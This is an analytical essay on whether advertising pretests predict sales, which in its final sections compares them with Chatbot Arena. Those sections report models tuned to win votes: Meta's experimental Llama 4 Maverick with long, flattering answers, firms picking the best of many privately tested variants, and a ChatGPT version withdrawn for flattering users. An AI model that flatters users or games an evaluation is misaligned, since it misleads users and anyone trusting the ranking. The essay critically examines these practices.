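*How TV-Advertising Works* (Lodish and colleagues, 1995) analysed 389 split-cable tests, which makes five pairs look especially few. Some tests varied the amount of advertising, and others compared different ads. For 140 of them, the sponsors filled in questionnaires about the advertising and the market. The data did not show a strong relationship between standard recall or persuasion scores and the effect on sales.

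This is the best American evidence against pretesting, but it doesn't show that the scores were worthless. A pretest can't closely match a sales figure that is partly luck. Dubé (2014), in *Big Data and Accountability in Marketing*, points out that each experiment had about 3,000 households and that fewer than half found a significant effect, even at the lenient 20% level. Suppose a pretest score has a correlation of 0.6 with an ad's true effect on sales, and half the variation in the measured effects is noise. The score's correlation with the measured effects would then be 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. It would be lower still if the sponsors mostly ran ads that had scored well, because there would be few poor scores to compare them with.

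Larger experiments would help, but an informative one may need more than 10 million person-weeks of data. That figure comes from work Dubé cites by Lewis and Rao, who ran 25 field experiments on online advertising with big American retailers and brokerages. Most advertisers could never run a test that large for each new ad. Pretests are appealing partly because the sales they are supposed to predict are so hard to measure.

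The foundation's project kept only pairs with a clear sales difference, which removed much of the noise but also made the prediction easier. The larger collection used by Lodish and colleagues is closer to the decisions advertisers face, but its noise could make a useful test look ineffective. A pretest that is moderately good at finding large sales differences and nearly useless for small ones would fit both sets of results.

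Nobody seems likely to settle the matter by repeating the larger study. Hu, Lodish and Krieger updated it with newer experiments about a decade later, in *An Analysis of Real World TV Advertising Tests*, but they could not afford to gather the survey information again because the original had cost more than $1 million.

### Checking a pretest against memory

Because sales data are expensive, some researchers check predictions about ads against how well people remember them instead. Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles*, used 96 pairs of American magazine ads published between 1981 and 2002. Both ads in a pair were for the same brand and product, and Gallup & Robinson had measured recall the day after people saw them. The researchers wanted to know which methods could identify the better-remembered ad in each pair.

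The pretest was right 57% of the time. The researchers' own method, a checklist of 195 principles drawn from earlier research on persuasion, was right for 74.5% of the pairs. Trained raters judged how well each ad followed principles such as identifying the product's benefits, and the researchers combined five people's ratings of each ad. A single rater using the checklist was right 61% of the time. People with some advertising experience who relied on their own judgement were right 55% of the time, although they expected to be right 85% of the time.

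The 57% figure is limited evidence about commercial pretesting. The participants were online workers who earned ten cents a pair and had to imagine that they were shopping when the ad first appeared, in some cases 30 years earlier. They rated how likely they were to look into the brand, compare it with others and buy it, and questions about buying were among the worst performers in the foundation's project. The three versions of the procedure were right 62%, 51% and 58% of the time, so accuracy depended on the details of the procedure. The researchers also used a question about buying to predict a result about memory.

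Wright (2016), in *Predicting what?*, defended using recall, arguing that small changes in sales are hard to separate from a market's random movements. But Wright expected recall to be a poor guide to sales, because what people remember in an interview differs from what comes to mind in a shop. A method that predicts recall may therefore not increase the advertiser's revenue.

Hartnett, Greenacre and colleagues (2020), in *Extending validity testing of the Persuasion Principles Index*, tested the checklist against sales for 242 pairs of television commercials for cheap everyday products, using data supplied by Mars. It picked the better seller in 55% of pairs, with a margin of error from 49% to 61%, so it may have been no better than guessing. The drop in accuracy could be due to the switch from recall to sales, from print to television, or from expensive products to cheap ones. The margin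 of error was 12 percentage points wide even with 242 pairs, and the foundation had only five pairs.

### Weak prediction or a taste for dull ads?

The American evidence gives much stronger support to the complaint that pretests predict sales weakly than to the complaint that they favour dull work. A weak test will reject some brilliant ads, but it will also reject some dull ads that would have sold well and approve some daring ones that flop. To show that a test favours dullness, critics would need to show that its mistakes usually favour the duller ad. In the foundation's project, average liking was wrong in two of 15 comparisons, but Haley and Baldinger describe the commercials only as a group, so readers can't tell what kind of ad those mistakes favoured.

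The limited evidence on liking scores goes against the idea that pretests make commercials bland, since viewers gave low marks to commercials that bored them. The idea is more plausible for persuasion scores. Kuse lists features that help explain high scores on ARSgroup's test, including a new product feature, a claim of superiority, a comparison with competitors, a demonstration of the product in use, frequent mentions of the brand name and ample screen time for the product. In *Advertising today's sale or brand building for tomorrow*, Blair (who was president of the company that sold the test) and Schroiff quote the advice that followed from such data, which was to focus on the product and avoid "superfluous" details.

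An agency that followed this list would produce commercials that were specific and informative but had a lot in common with each other. The list leaves room for originality in what an ad says, because the feature most strongly associated with a high score was a message that set the brand apart from its rivals. It leaves less room for originality in how the ad says it, so "1984" and "Gorilla" would both have started at a disadvantage.

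Whether advertisers should mind depends on how well persuasion scores predict sales. If the scores predict sales correctly 91% of the time, as ARSgroup's own figures indicate, then product demonstrations score well because they sell, and advertisers have little reason to object. If the relationship is as weak as Lodish and colleagues found, a company that enforces a minimum persuasion score gives up its unusual ads for little gain in sales.

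## British award campaigns with and without pretests

The American experiments compared individual commercials, usually by sales over a year or less. The main British evidence comes from an awards competition and compares whole campaigns, including their effect on profit. Since 1980, agencies and their clients have entered the IPA's Effectiveness Awards by writing case studies of what their advertising achieved. The IPA keeps more than 1,600 of these in a databank.

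Les Binet of the agency DDB and the consultant Peter Field analysed nearly 1,000 of the cases for a 2007 book. They found that campaigns that used pretest data reported much smaller business effects than those that didn't. In The Marketing Society's *The dangers of common sense*, Binet suggested that pretesting might be making ads less effective, but added, "We can't prove that". Field later wrote in a post for WARC that the gap was widest for profit.

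### A check on 124 campaigns

Binet and Field counted a campaign as pretested if its case study mentioned a pretest. That could mislead, because an agency with spectacular sales might not mention a pretest, while an agency with a weak case might pad it with good pretest scores. The awards' organizers later began asking every entrant whether the campaign had been pretested. In another post for WARC, Field looked at 124 recent campaigns for which the answer was certain. Of the untested campaigns, 21% reached the top band of profit growth, compared with 13% of the pretested ones.

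Field doesn't give the size of the two groups. If they were equal, the percentages represent about 13 of 62 campaigns and 8 of 62. If pretesting made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 24% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. The data would fit anything from a 5-point advantage for pretested campaigns to a 21-point advantage for untested ones. A study would need about 340 campaigns in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 8 points.

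Field also found that campaigns did better if the advertiser used tracking, which means surveying the public while the ads are running. He concluded that most of the pretested campaigns with good profit growth owed it to tracking. If advertisers who pretest also tend to track, the 13% figure may make pretesting look better than it is. But tracking could also be associated with success because an agency with months of survey data can write a more convincing award entry. There were perhaps eight successful pretested campaigns, too few to separate these influences.

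### Quick sales and slow profits

Binet and Field later looked at the results over time. Field recalls in *Pre-testing Has Transformed Marketing Effectiveness* (2024) that pretested campaigns sold more in the short term, but untested ones sold far more after that. He attributes this to untested campaigns being more likely to be emotional, because emotional advertising takes longer to have its full effect.

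This explanation holds only if emotional ads are more profitable and pretests undervalue them. On the first point, Binet reports that ads in the databank that aimed only to produce a feeling were twice as profitable as ads that used feeling to support a rational argument. Much of the profit seemed to come from higher prices. Emotional campaigns were good at getting people to talk about a brand, and people will pay more for a brand that everyone is talking about.

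On the second, Field argues that traditional pretests are poor at predicting whether buyers will accept a higher price, because they grew out of a theory that ads work by persuading people with a message. In ARSgroup's raffle, for example, the prizes cost people nothing, so an ad that made loyal buyers willing to pay 10% more would not raise the ad's score.

Viewers may also be unable to report how an ad affected them. Alastair Goode, who studied whether people prefer products from ads they have already seen, argues that an ad can change how people feel about a brand without their knowing the ad was responsible. He thinks this effect takes about a day to settle, so an interview straight after the ad would miss it.

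Goode's company, Cogresearch, sells a test designed to detect it. The company asks people what they associate with a brand, then shows them the ad. The next day, it asks what they associate with the brand because of the ad and what they associated with it before. Some people misremember their earlier opinion, and Cogresearch treats the change as an effect of the ad that they did not notice. Field says the company found that traditional pretests favour ads with an explicit message. However, people misremember their opinions for many reasons, so the method needs a comparison group that never saw the ad.

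BrainJuicer (now System1) reported similar results from Canada. It tested four ads that had won prizes for their effect on sales, and compared each with a competitor's ad from about the same time. According to Wood, who worked there, the prizewinners scored higher on emotion, while the competitors' ads scored higher on persuasion in most pairs. BrainJuicer tested all eight ads after they had run, so viewers may have warmed to the prizewinners partly because they had seen them more often.

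If Field is right, both charges against pretesting hold for the older tests, which picked the less profitable kind of ad. But those ads were bland only in that they were unemotional, and a commercial with an explicit message can be specific and even provocative. The complaint also applies less to pretests that give weight to how much people like an ad. Binet found liking to be the best guide to success among the usual measures, much as the American project had.

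### Who enters, and who tests

Harry Guild, a data scientist at the agency BBH, objected that award entries will mislead anyone who uses them to learn what makes campaigns succeed, because the failures are missing. The media agency the7stars agreed, and added that the entries tend to come from large brands with large budgets.

In *Good, better, best and f\*\*\* the rest?*, Binet replied that he and Field had included entries that the judges rejected, some of them "clunkers", and had compared degrees of success. He likened the entrants to professional footballers, all of them good, but some much better than others. He accepted that the sample was still biased and offered little evidence about really bad advertising.

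That is a serious limitation here, because pretests are mostly meant to prevent bad advertising. Suppose that of 100 untested campaigns, 12 are triumphs, 45 do modestly well and 43 flop, while of 100 pretested campaigns, 12 are triumphs, 80 do modestly well and 8 flop. Pretesting has prevented 35 flops without reducing the number of triumphs. But if agencies enter everything except the flops, triumphs will make up 12 of the 57 untested entries (21%) and 12 of the 92 pretested ones (13%), the same percentages Field reported. The numbers are invented, but they show how a useful test could look harmful in this databank.

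Companies that pretest may also differ from companies that don't. Martin Beverley, a former strategy chief at the agency Adam & Eve/DDB, says in Campaign's *Is pre-testing a 'no-brainer'?* that pretests are popular because clients work in complex organisations with many stakeholders. A company where 12 people must approve an ad will probably want a score to settle arguments, and its ads will probably be cautious with or without the test. Comparing its campaigns with those of a company where one enthusiast decides would make pretesting seem to cause the caution.

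### Tests that measure emotion

In 2024 Field wrote that he agreed "entirely" with the columnist Mark Ritson's case for pretesting. This was at most a partial reversal, since his earlier posts had attacked the older methods but praised BrainJuicer's. He disclosed that he had taken part in the study that validated BrainJuicer's test.

Field's newer figures from the databank do look very different from those of 2007. Screen Voice's *AWARD-WINNING CAMPAIGNS ARE MORE LIKELY TO USE QUANTITATIVE PRE-TESTING* (2024) gives the changes between 1998 and 2022:

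| Share of campaigns | Pretested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 33% → 60% | 42% → 53% |
| Very large growth in market share | 30–33% throughout | 39% → 26% |
| Very large growth in pricing power | 4% → 10% | 9% → 4% |

Pretested campaigns moved ahead on market share only because the untested ones got worse. If better tests had produced better campaigns, the market-share figure for pretested campaigns should have risen, as their pricing-power figure did. Perhaps the companies that don't pretest have changed. Pretesting has spread to more than four in ten entrants and 51% of winners, and the companies that still don't use it may have smaller budgets. If the bias in award entries is a reason to reject the 2007 result, it is also a reason to reject this one.

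Ritson's argument in Mini MBA's *Pre-testing ads is not divisive, it's a no-brainer* relies mostly on the example of the broadcaster Sky. Before hiring System1, Sky asked it to rate old commercials whose effects Sky had already estimated with its own statistical models and more than four years of data. When Sky multiplied System1's prediction for each ad by the money spent showing it, the result had a "near-perfect correlation" with Sky's estimates.

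Multiplying the score by the budget makes this result much less impressive, because an ad with a £10 million budget will usually sell more than one with a £500,000 budget, whatever is in it. Suppose budgets vary three times as much as the ads' sales per pound, comparing standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. A random score that varied as much as sales per pound would, once multiplied by the budget, have a correlation of 0.9 with total sales on that scale. Sky would learn more by checking whether the score predicts sales per pound, which Ritson doesn't report.

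Sky now pretests about 400 commercials a year. For Christmas 2023 it had System1 test six ideas for its film channel. A montage of great movie moments won clearly, though Ritson calls it the "least flashy, least complicated" proposal and the team had expected to need something bigger. Critics could cite this as a strong example of pretests favoring bland ads. Sky dropped the other five ideas immediately, so nobody knows whether one of them would have brought in more subscribers. Because it tests so many ads, Sky could find out whether low-scoring ones sometimes do better by occasionally running one in a few regions.

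System1 itself makes a more modest claim. It predicts growth from the star rating together with "extra share of voice", which is a brand's share of the advertising in its market minus its share of sales. System1 says that with 10 points of extra share of voice, an average two-star ad adds half a percentage point of market share and a five-star ad adds three, though only 4% of ads get five stars. Tindall (2024), who works for System1, says in *The best and wurst of pre-testing* that the rating and extra share of voice together predict about half of advertising's effects. The company also says that in a study of more than 4,000 ads, adding the rating to the spending data nearly doubled the accuracy of its predictions. If both statements describe the same analysis, the rating accounts for about a quarter of the variation. That would make it very useful, but advertisers who relied on it could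 still make many expensive mistakes.

The largest validation of a more traditional test came from Millward Brown, which sold a pretest called Link. Campaign Brief's *Millward Brown reveals the most comprehensive advertising pre-testing validation ever conducted* compares Link scores with eight weeks of sales for 1,795 television ads for packaged goods in 33 countries. The score combined persuasion with a measure of how engaging the ad was and how clearly viewers connected it with the brand. Ads with strong scores were four times as likely as ads with weak scores to produce a large sales return, and 76% of the strong ads gained market share.

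The 76% is hard to judge without the figure for all ads, which one reader of the announcement put at about 70% without giving a source. The same reader asked how the company had chosen 1,795 ads from a database of 45,000, which isn't in the announcement. Eight weeks is also a period over which Field would expect the older kind of test to do well. Even so, purely emotional ads for established brands tended to beat purely rational ones. For new brands it was the other way round, and ads that combined the two did best. Kantar, which now sells Link, cites further checks against sales and long-term brand strength in *Can ad testing really predict sales impact?*, along with a verification by the Marketing Accountability Standards Board.

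Rachel Kennedy, a professor at the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute in Adelaide, had no pretest to sell when she looked at the evidence. The institute's *To pre-test or not to pre-test?* reports that she found no consistent evidence that traditional measures reliably predict sales. She told a conference in Sydney that some methods were good at picking out the best and worst ads but did poorly with those in the middle, where most ads fall (WARC reported the talk). Millward Brown's result could therefore be correct and still not help much, because it compares strong ads with weak ones, while an advertiser often has to choose between two average ones.

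Kennedy made an exception for humour and recommended pretesting any ad meant to be funny, because marketers are notoriously bad at telling whether the public will laugh. A company nervous about a joke might run it only if it pretests well, so in this case testing could make advertising less bland.

She also warned that there were few peer-reviewed studies of the newer methods. One of the few is *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*, which compared several ways of measuring people's responses to ads. Activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward, best predicted how the market responded. This gives some support to measuring feelings, although scanning someone's brain is very different from asking them to pick a picture of a face.

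### The cost of dull ads

System1, Field and Adam Morgan, who founded the consultancy Eatbigfish, have also estimated the extra cost of dull advertising, using two separate calculations. System1 and its partners report Field's estimate, based on the IPA databank, that advertisers must spend 2.6 times as much on a dull campaign as on an interesting one to get the same very large growth in market share, and twice as much to get the same profit growth. Morgan puts the extra cost of a dull British campaign at about £10 million in Contagious' *You have to spend roughly £10m more on media*.

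"Dull" here means rational, and "interesting" means the campaign got people talking. People tend to talk about campaigns that are already doing well, so some of the difference may result from success rather than cause it.

The second calculation produces much larger sums. System1 took its four quarters of American television ads, from liveliest to dullest, and used their star ratings to predict how much a brand with 5% of the market and 15% of the advertising would grow. Ads in the liveliest quarter would add 1.3 points of market share a year, and those in the dullest 0.1. Advertisers had spent $10.5 billion on the dullest quarter, and System1 calculated that they would need to spend another $109 billion to match the growth from the liveliest. Including the two middle quarters brought the total to $189 billion, nearly three times total American spending on television advertising.

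None of these calculations uses measured sales. An ad that leaves most people feeling nothing gets a low star rating almost by definition, and the calculation then turns that rating into low growth. It also assumes that growth rises in proportion to spending. On that assumption, a brand with a very dull ad couldn't catch up even if it bought all the advertising in its market, because the 95 points of extra share of voice would add only about one point of growth.

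Morgan and his partners also tested 30 seconds of a cow chewing grass, and it scored higher than half of the ads in System1's database. Morgan takes this as a sign of how bad most advertising is, but it is also a reason to doubt the score. The footage is pleasant, uneventful and unlikely to offend anyone, so the test may reward one kind of blandness even as it penalises another.

Morgan attributes dull advertising to four causes, none of them pretests: the growth of ads designed for immediate sales, the need to simplify ads to fit many channels, brands copying each other, and budget cuts. This explanation suits a company that sells pretests, but it could also be right, and the databank isn't enough to settle the question.

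System1's follow-up, *Cure for Dull*, at least uses a result measured outside the pretest. On social media feeds that people scroll through quickly, only 34% of people paid any attention to the dullest ads, and those who did watched for about a second. However, dull ads are often short, and the average ad of 5 to 20 seconds leaves 44% of viewers neutral, compared with 36% for the average ad of 40 to 60 seconds. Some of the apparent effect of dullness may therefore come from length.

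### A new formula, and scores without viewers

System1 also worked on the other large recent study, Effie's *The Creative Dividend* (2026). The company matched viewers' responses to 1,265 campaigns entered for the Effie awards, which are also based on business results. According to The Stable, creative quality and media spending together accounted for 60.1% of the results on average, and for 98.3% in some categories. The 98.3% figure is more likely to come from fitting a model to a small number of campaigns than from a real ability to predict their results. This study, too, relies on award entries, and it doesn't compare pretested campaigns with untested ones. Independent evidence remains scarce, and Feldwick notes in *The Feldwick Factor* that little public information exists about how often any pretest rejects a good ad or passes a bad one.

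Emotional tests could make ads more alike even if they make them less dull, because agencies can learn what raises the score. Brands that follow the same advice could then all pass a pretest with similar ads. Ed Hayne, a strategy director at the agency Grey, says in Creative Salon's *Is it time to rethink pre-testing?* that agencies know an ad about Christmas should do well on emotion because people already love Christmas. Tindall mentions years of research showing that dogs make ads more effective, and accepts that, in the wrong hands, such findings encourage "paint by numbers" advertising.

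Coca-Cola's 2024 Christmas ad also scored highly in pretests, Screen Voice reports, but drew sharp criticism on social media once people learned that the company had made it with AI. The consultant Guy Murphy thought the episode might mostly be a test of whether AI could reproduce an existing formula.

Testing companies now also use AI to predict the scores without showing the ad to anyone. Briefly's *New AI Study Shows Effie UK Winners Outperform on Emotion, Attention* summarises a study by DAIVID, which sells such predictions. Its software gave the 2024 winners of the British Effie awards higher scores than the other campaigns for positive emotion, attention and brand recall. This is weaker evidence than a test against sales, because the judges who chose the winners had read about the campaigns and may have favoured the same features that the software scores highly. Software trained on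 earlier viewers' reactions will also tend to repeat their mistakes, and it will have the least relevant data when an ad is unlike anything those viewers saw.

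## Chatbot Arena: what voters reward and how companies test for it

An advertising agency that knows what raises a pretest score can design its ads to score well, and a chatbot company can likewise tailor its chatbot to win votes on Chatbot Arena. A company has plenty to gain from ranking high on the site's leaderboard. Arena releases some of its votes together with the chatbots' answers, so researchers can check what voters rewarded.

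### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena still turns blind votes into Bradley-Terry scores, and much of its recent work has been deciding which votes to count. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site discards votes from conversations where the visitor tried to get a model to reveal its name, limits how often a very common prompt can count, and removes voters who seem to choose arbitrarily.

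Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from some ordinary chats with a single model, which it turns into blind comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and any model from the same company as the one that had answered earlier. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking in the last week of November 2026 with 1,527 points. Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, and Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1,512. Claude Opus 4.8, in 30th place, had 1,482. The scores follow the chess convention, which uses powers of ten instead of *e*, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With a lead of 45 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would win only about 56% of the votes that pick a winner between it and Claude Opus 4.8. Because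 the scores are so close, a small advantage in style can move a model up many places.

Arena has also added rankings that depend less on votes. One ranks agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) by signs such as whether people download the files they produce and how often people have to correct them. Another, from October 2026, counts failures such as claiming to have finished a job that isn't done. These measures are closer to an outside criterion than votes are, but the chat ranking is still based on preferences.

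Arena's customers include AI developers, according to its *FAQ*, so it has a financial interest in disputes about how it treats the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's paid evaluation service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

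### Length, lists and enthusiasm

In 2024 some users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, suspected that voters were responding to the look of the answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for how much the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, the term starts from this ratio:

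(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Two answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. LMSYS put the style features on a common scale and estimated their effects together with the models' scores. A model's score then reflects only the wins that its style can't explain.

Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these effects are measured per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 56% of the time. That is worth about 43 rating points, nearly the gap between first and 30th place in November 2026. Lists seemed to matter more (0.111) when LMSYS left length out of the calculation, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

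The correction changed some rankings considerably:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6th → 11th | 4th → 11th |
| Grok-2-mini | 6th → 18th | 5th → 13th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th → 4th | 2nd → 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th → 10th | 14th → 7th |

Correcting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th on all prompts, while correcting for formatting alone raised it to 8th. Its plain layout therefore seems to have lost it more votes than its brevity did.

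Voters may have been right to prefer longer answers, which may contain more of what the user needs. In that case, style control takes away credit for substance. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. A randomized trial that varied length and kept the content fixed would help separate the effect of length from that of content, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

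Style control also adjusts only for the features its designers chose to measure. The 2024 version did not cover hedging or refusals, which researchers have measured in a separate set of ratings called PRISM.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and tone in April 2025. The researchers used a Gemini model to label each answer's tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers attributed this to users who ask for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

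The 64% probably overstates the effect of enthusiasm alone, since enthusiastic answers may also be longer or come from better models. Once the researchers accounted for those differences, a very positive tone had an effect of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emoji had almost no effect (−0.004), so emoji may be common in the answers voters choose without influencing the choice.

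Arena now uses style control by default for ordinary chat. In August 2025 it dropped style control from its search ranking after noticing that style affected votes differently there. Voters' preference for length and formatting may therefore depend on what they are trying to do.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta gave the clearest demonstration of what tuning for these votes can achieve. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, as the site was then called, enough for second place. But that score came from an "experimental chat version" that was different from the model people could download.

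LMArena responded by releasing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, in The Decoder, describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. One reader of the newsletter thezvi complained that it was hard to find an answer that didn't open by praising the user's question. Chen and colleagues found that the model and Grok-3 both dropped in the ranking once they controlled for style and tone, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

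LMArena also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of the models above it had been available for some time.

LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a special version tuned to win people's votes, and it promised to change its rules.

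Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. In Meta's defence, LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models, and Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name. But nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

Two versions of one Meta model, with nearly the same name, ended up 30 places apart in the Chatbot Arena ranking. Meta did not publish what it had changed, so differences other than style could account for some of the gap. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain unless tuning for conversation had a large effect. The case is much weaker evidence about whether the winner would have served people worse, because Meta never released that experimental version for general use. The public got the version that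 did badly in the vote.

### Private tests and a public score

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private Meta models, all tested in the month before the Llama 4 launch. The total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google had ten private models on the main site, and academic laboratories had none.

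A company could test all of these under code names, see the scores and publish only the best one. Singh and colleagues called this an "unstated policy" that benefited a few favoured companies. Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the charge of secrecy. It cited a March 2024 policy in which LMSYS (2024) explained that companies could test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. It also said that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine. The policy did disclose private testing, but LMArena promised to state "explicitly" in future that companies could test several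 variants, which suggests that it hadn't been explicit about this before.

They also argued about how much of the site's data went to open models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, though their estimates were close. LMArena said the share was 40.9% and accused the researchers of putting it at under 9%. The lower figure covers only models whose developers publish more than the weights. The researchers estimated another 29.7% for the remaining open models, for a total of 38.6%.

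### The best of 27

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants. Their scores will differ slightly because different people voted on each one. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true score, because the largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean.

Ten points is a realistic error for a new model. It is roughly the error expected after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, and Arena requires at least 1,000 for a private test. Singh and colleagues also got errors of about this size when they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped. Two copies would differ by at least 17 points about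 a quarter of the time. But a company that could publish either score would choose 1,069.

An extra 20 points would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equally rated rival from 50% to only 53%. But in the November 2026 ranking, they would have lifted Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which had 1,490 points, from 17th place to just behind the top four.

LMArena estimated a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 scores lies about 2.25 standard errors above the truth, so an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points. With that standard error, the best of 27 would gain 10 points. The two calculations differ mainly in how many votes each variant receives.

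Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but they gave two different results, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first result and 27 for the second. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's side objected that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and that finding the better variant is part of a benchmark's job. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues replied that assuming identical variants was unrealistic because versions of a model often differ in ability.

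Suppose the variants' true scores differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the error is still 10. The best of 27 would then score about 45 points above the average variant. About 36 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and 9 would be luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time, so much of it was probably real.

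More votes reduce the points a variant gained by luck, but not those it gained because voters really prefer its style. If a variant gained 20 points by luck over its first 1,200 votes, and Arena pools those votes with later ones, the excess falls to 7.5 points after another 2,000 votes. Claude Fable 5, the leader in September 2026, had 27,189 votes, according to IT之家, and with that many the excess would be less than one point. Selection by luck therefore matters most around a launch, when journalists report the new score.

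An advertiser who tests many versions of a commercial and runs the top scorer has the same problem. Suppose ten cuts of an ad all have a true persuasion score of 6, because 10% of viewers switch to the brand and 4% switch away from it. If the advertiser tests each cut on 500 people, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the best cut will score about 8.5 on average. Running that cut does no harm, since the others are no better, but the advertiser will expect too much of it. An agency that has to reach a minimum score can also get a mediocre ad approved by submitting enough cuts.

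One advantage of Arena over the ad pretest is that its voters keep judging a model after release. Advertisers seldom pay to pretest an ad again once it is running, and sales are usually too noisy to show that a score was 2.5 points too high. But an inflated Arena score pushes competitors down a public list, whereas the main person misled by an inflated pretest score is the advertiser who paid for it.

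Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still lets companies test several variants and learn the results privately. The site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version differs from the one tested. These rules address scores that are high by luck and a repeat of the Maverick case, but a company can still choose whichever of 27 styles voters like best. Arena doesn't want to prevent this, and has written that when testing helps models optimize for people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

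### Training on what voters ask

Private tests also give companies data. Every battle sends a real user's prompt to the companies whose models are answering, so a company with more variants on the site collects more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the prompts. Some of these can help a company prepare its models for later battles, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. The prompts are also an odd sample of what people want to know. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

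To measure how much training on Arena data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' respective training examples. The researchers then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using a GPT-4o model as the judge.

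| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In their summary, the researchers call the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% a "112%" gain. It brought the model only level with Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve.

LMArena objected that no people had voted in this experiment. ArenaHard's rankings of models agree very closely with the site's (the researchers cite a correlation of 98.6%). But those models differ in many ways, so the agreement doesn't guarantee that a model trained to score well with the judge would do equally well with voters. If it did, the gain would be worth about 200 points on the leaderboard, several times what a company could expect from picking the luckiest variant. I treat a gain that large as a reason for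 caution about the judge.

The flat MMLU result is weak evidence that the winners perform worse in actual use. It fits the researchers' view that the model had learned to suit one test. But few people use a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions, and practice on real requests could make a model more helpful without teaching it new facts. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring how well each of the three copies helped users.

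### Is the winning style bland?

Voters favored long, heavily formatted, eager answers. A neutral, factual tone was the closest thing to inoffensive in the Arena data, and it lost to almost everything else. These results don't fit the usual complaint that preference tests reward whatever nobody minds. Many people found the experimental Maverick's answers irritating, yet the model did very well in the vote. The counting rule for pairwise votes allows a model to rank high while annoying a large minority.

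"Made for the test" describes this style better than "bland". A voter on Arena usually compares two answers to their own question, often without checking whether either is right. Length and headings suggest effort at a glance, and a compliment is pleasant the first time. People who use the same chatbot every day get tired of the compliments, but a vote on one comparison doesn't measure that. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

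The ads that did well in ARSgroup's raffle were similarly made for their test, since naming the brand often helps when viewers choose a brand minutes later. They weren't designed to be inoffensive either.

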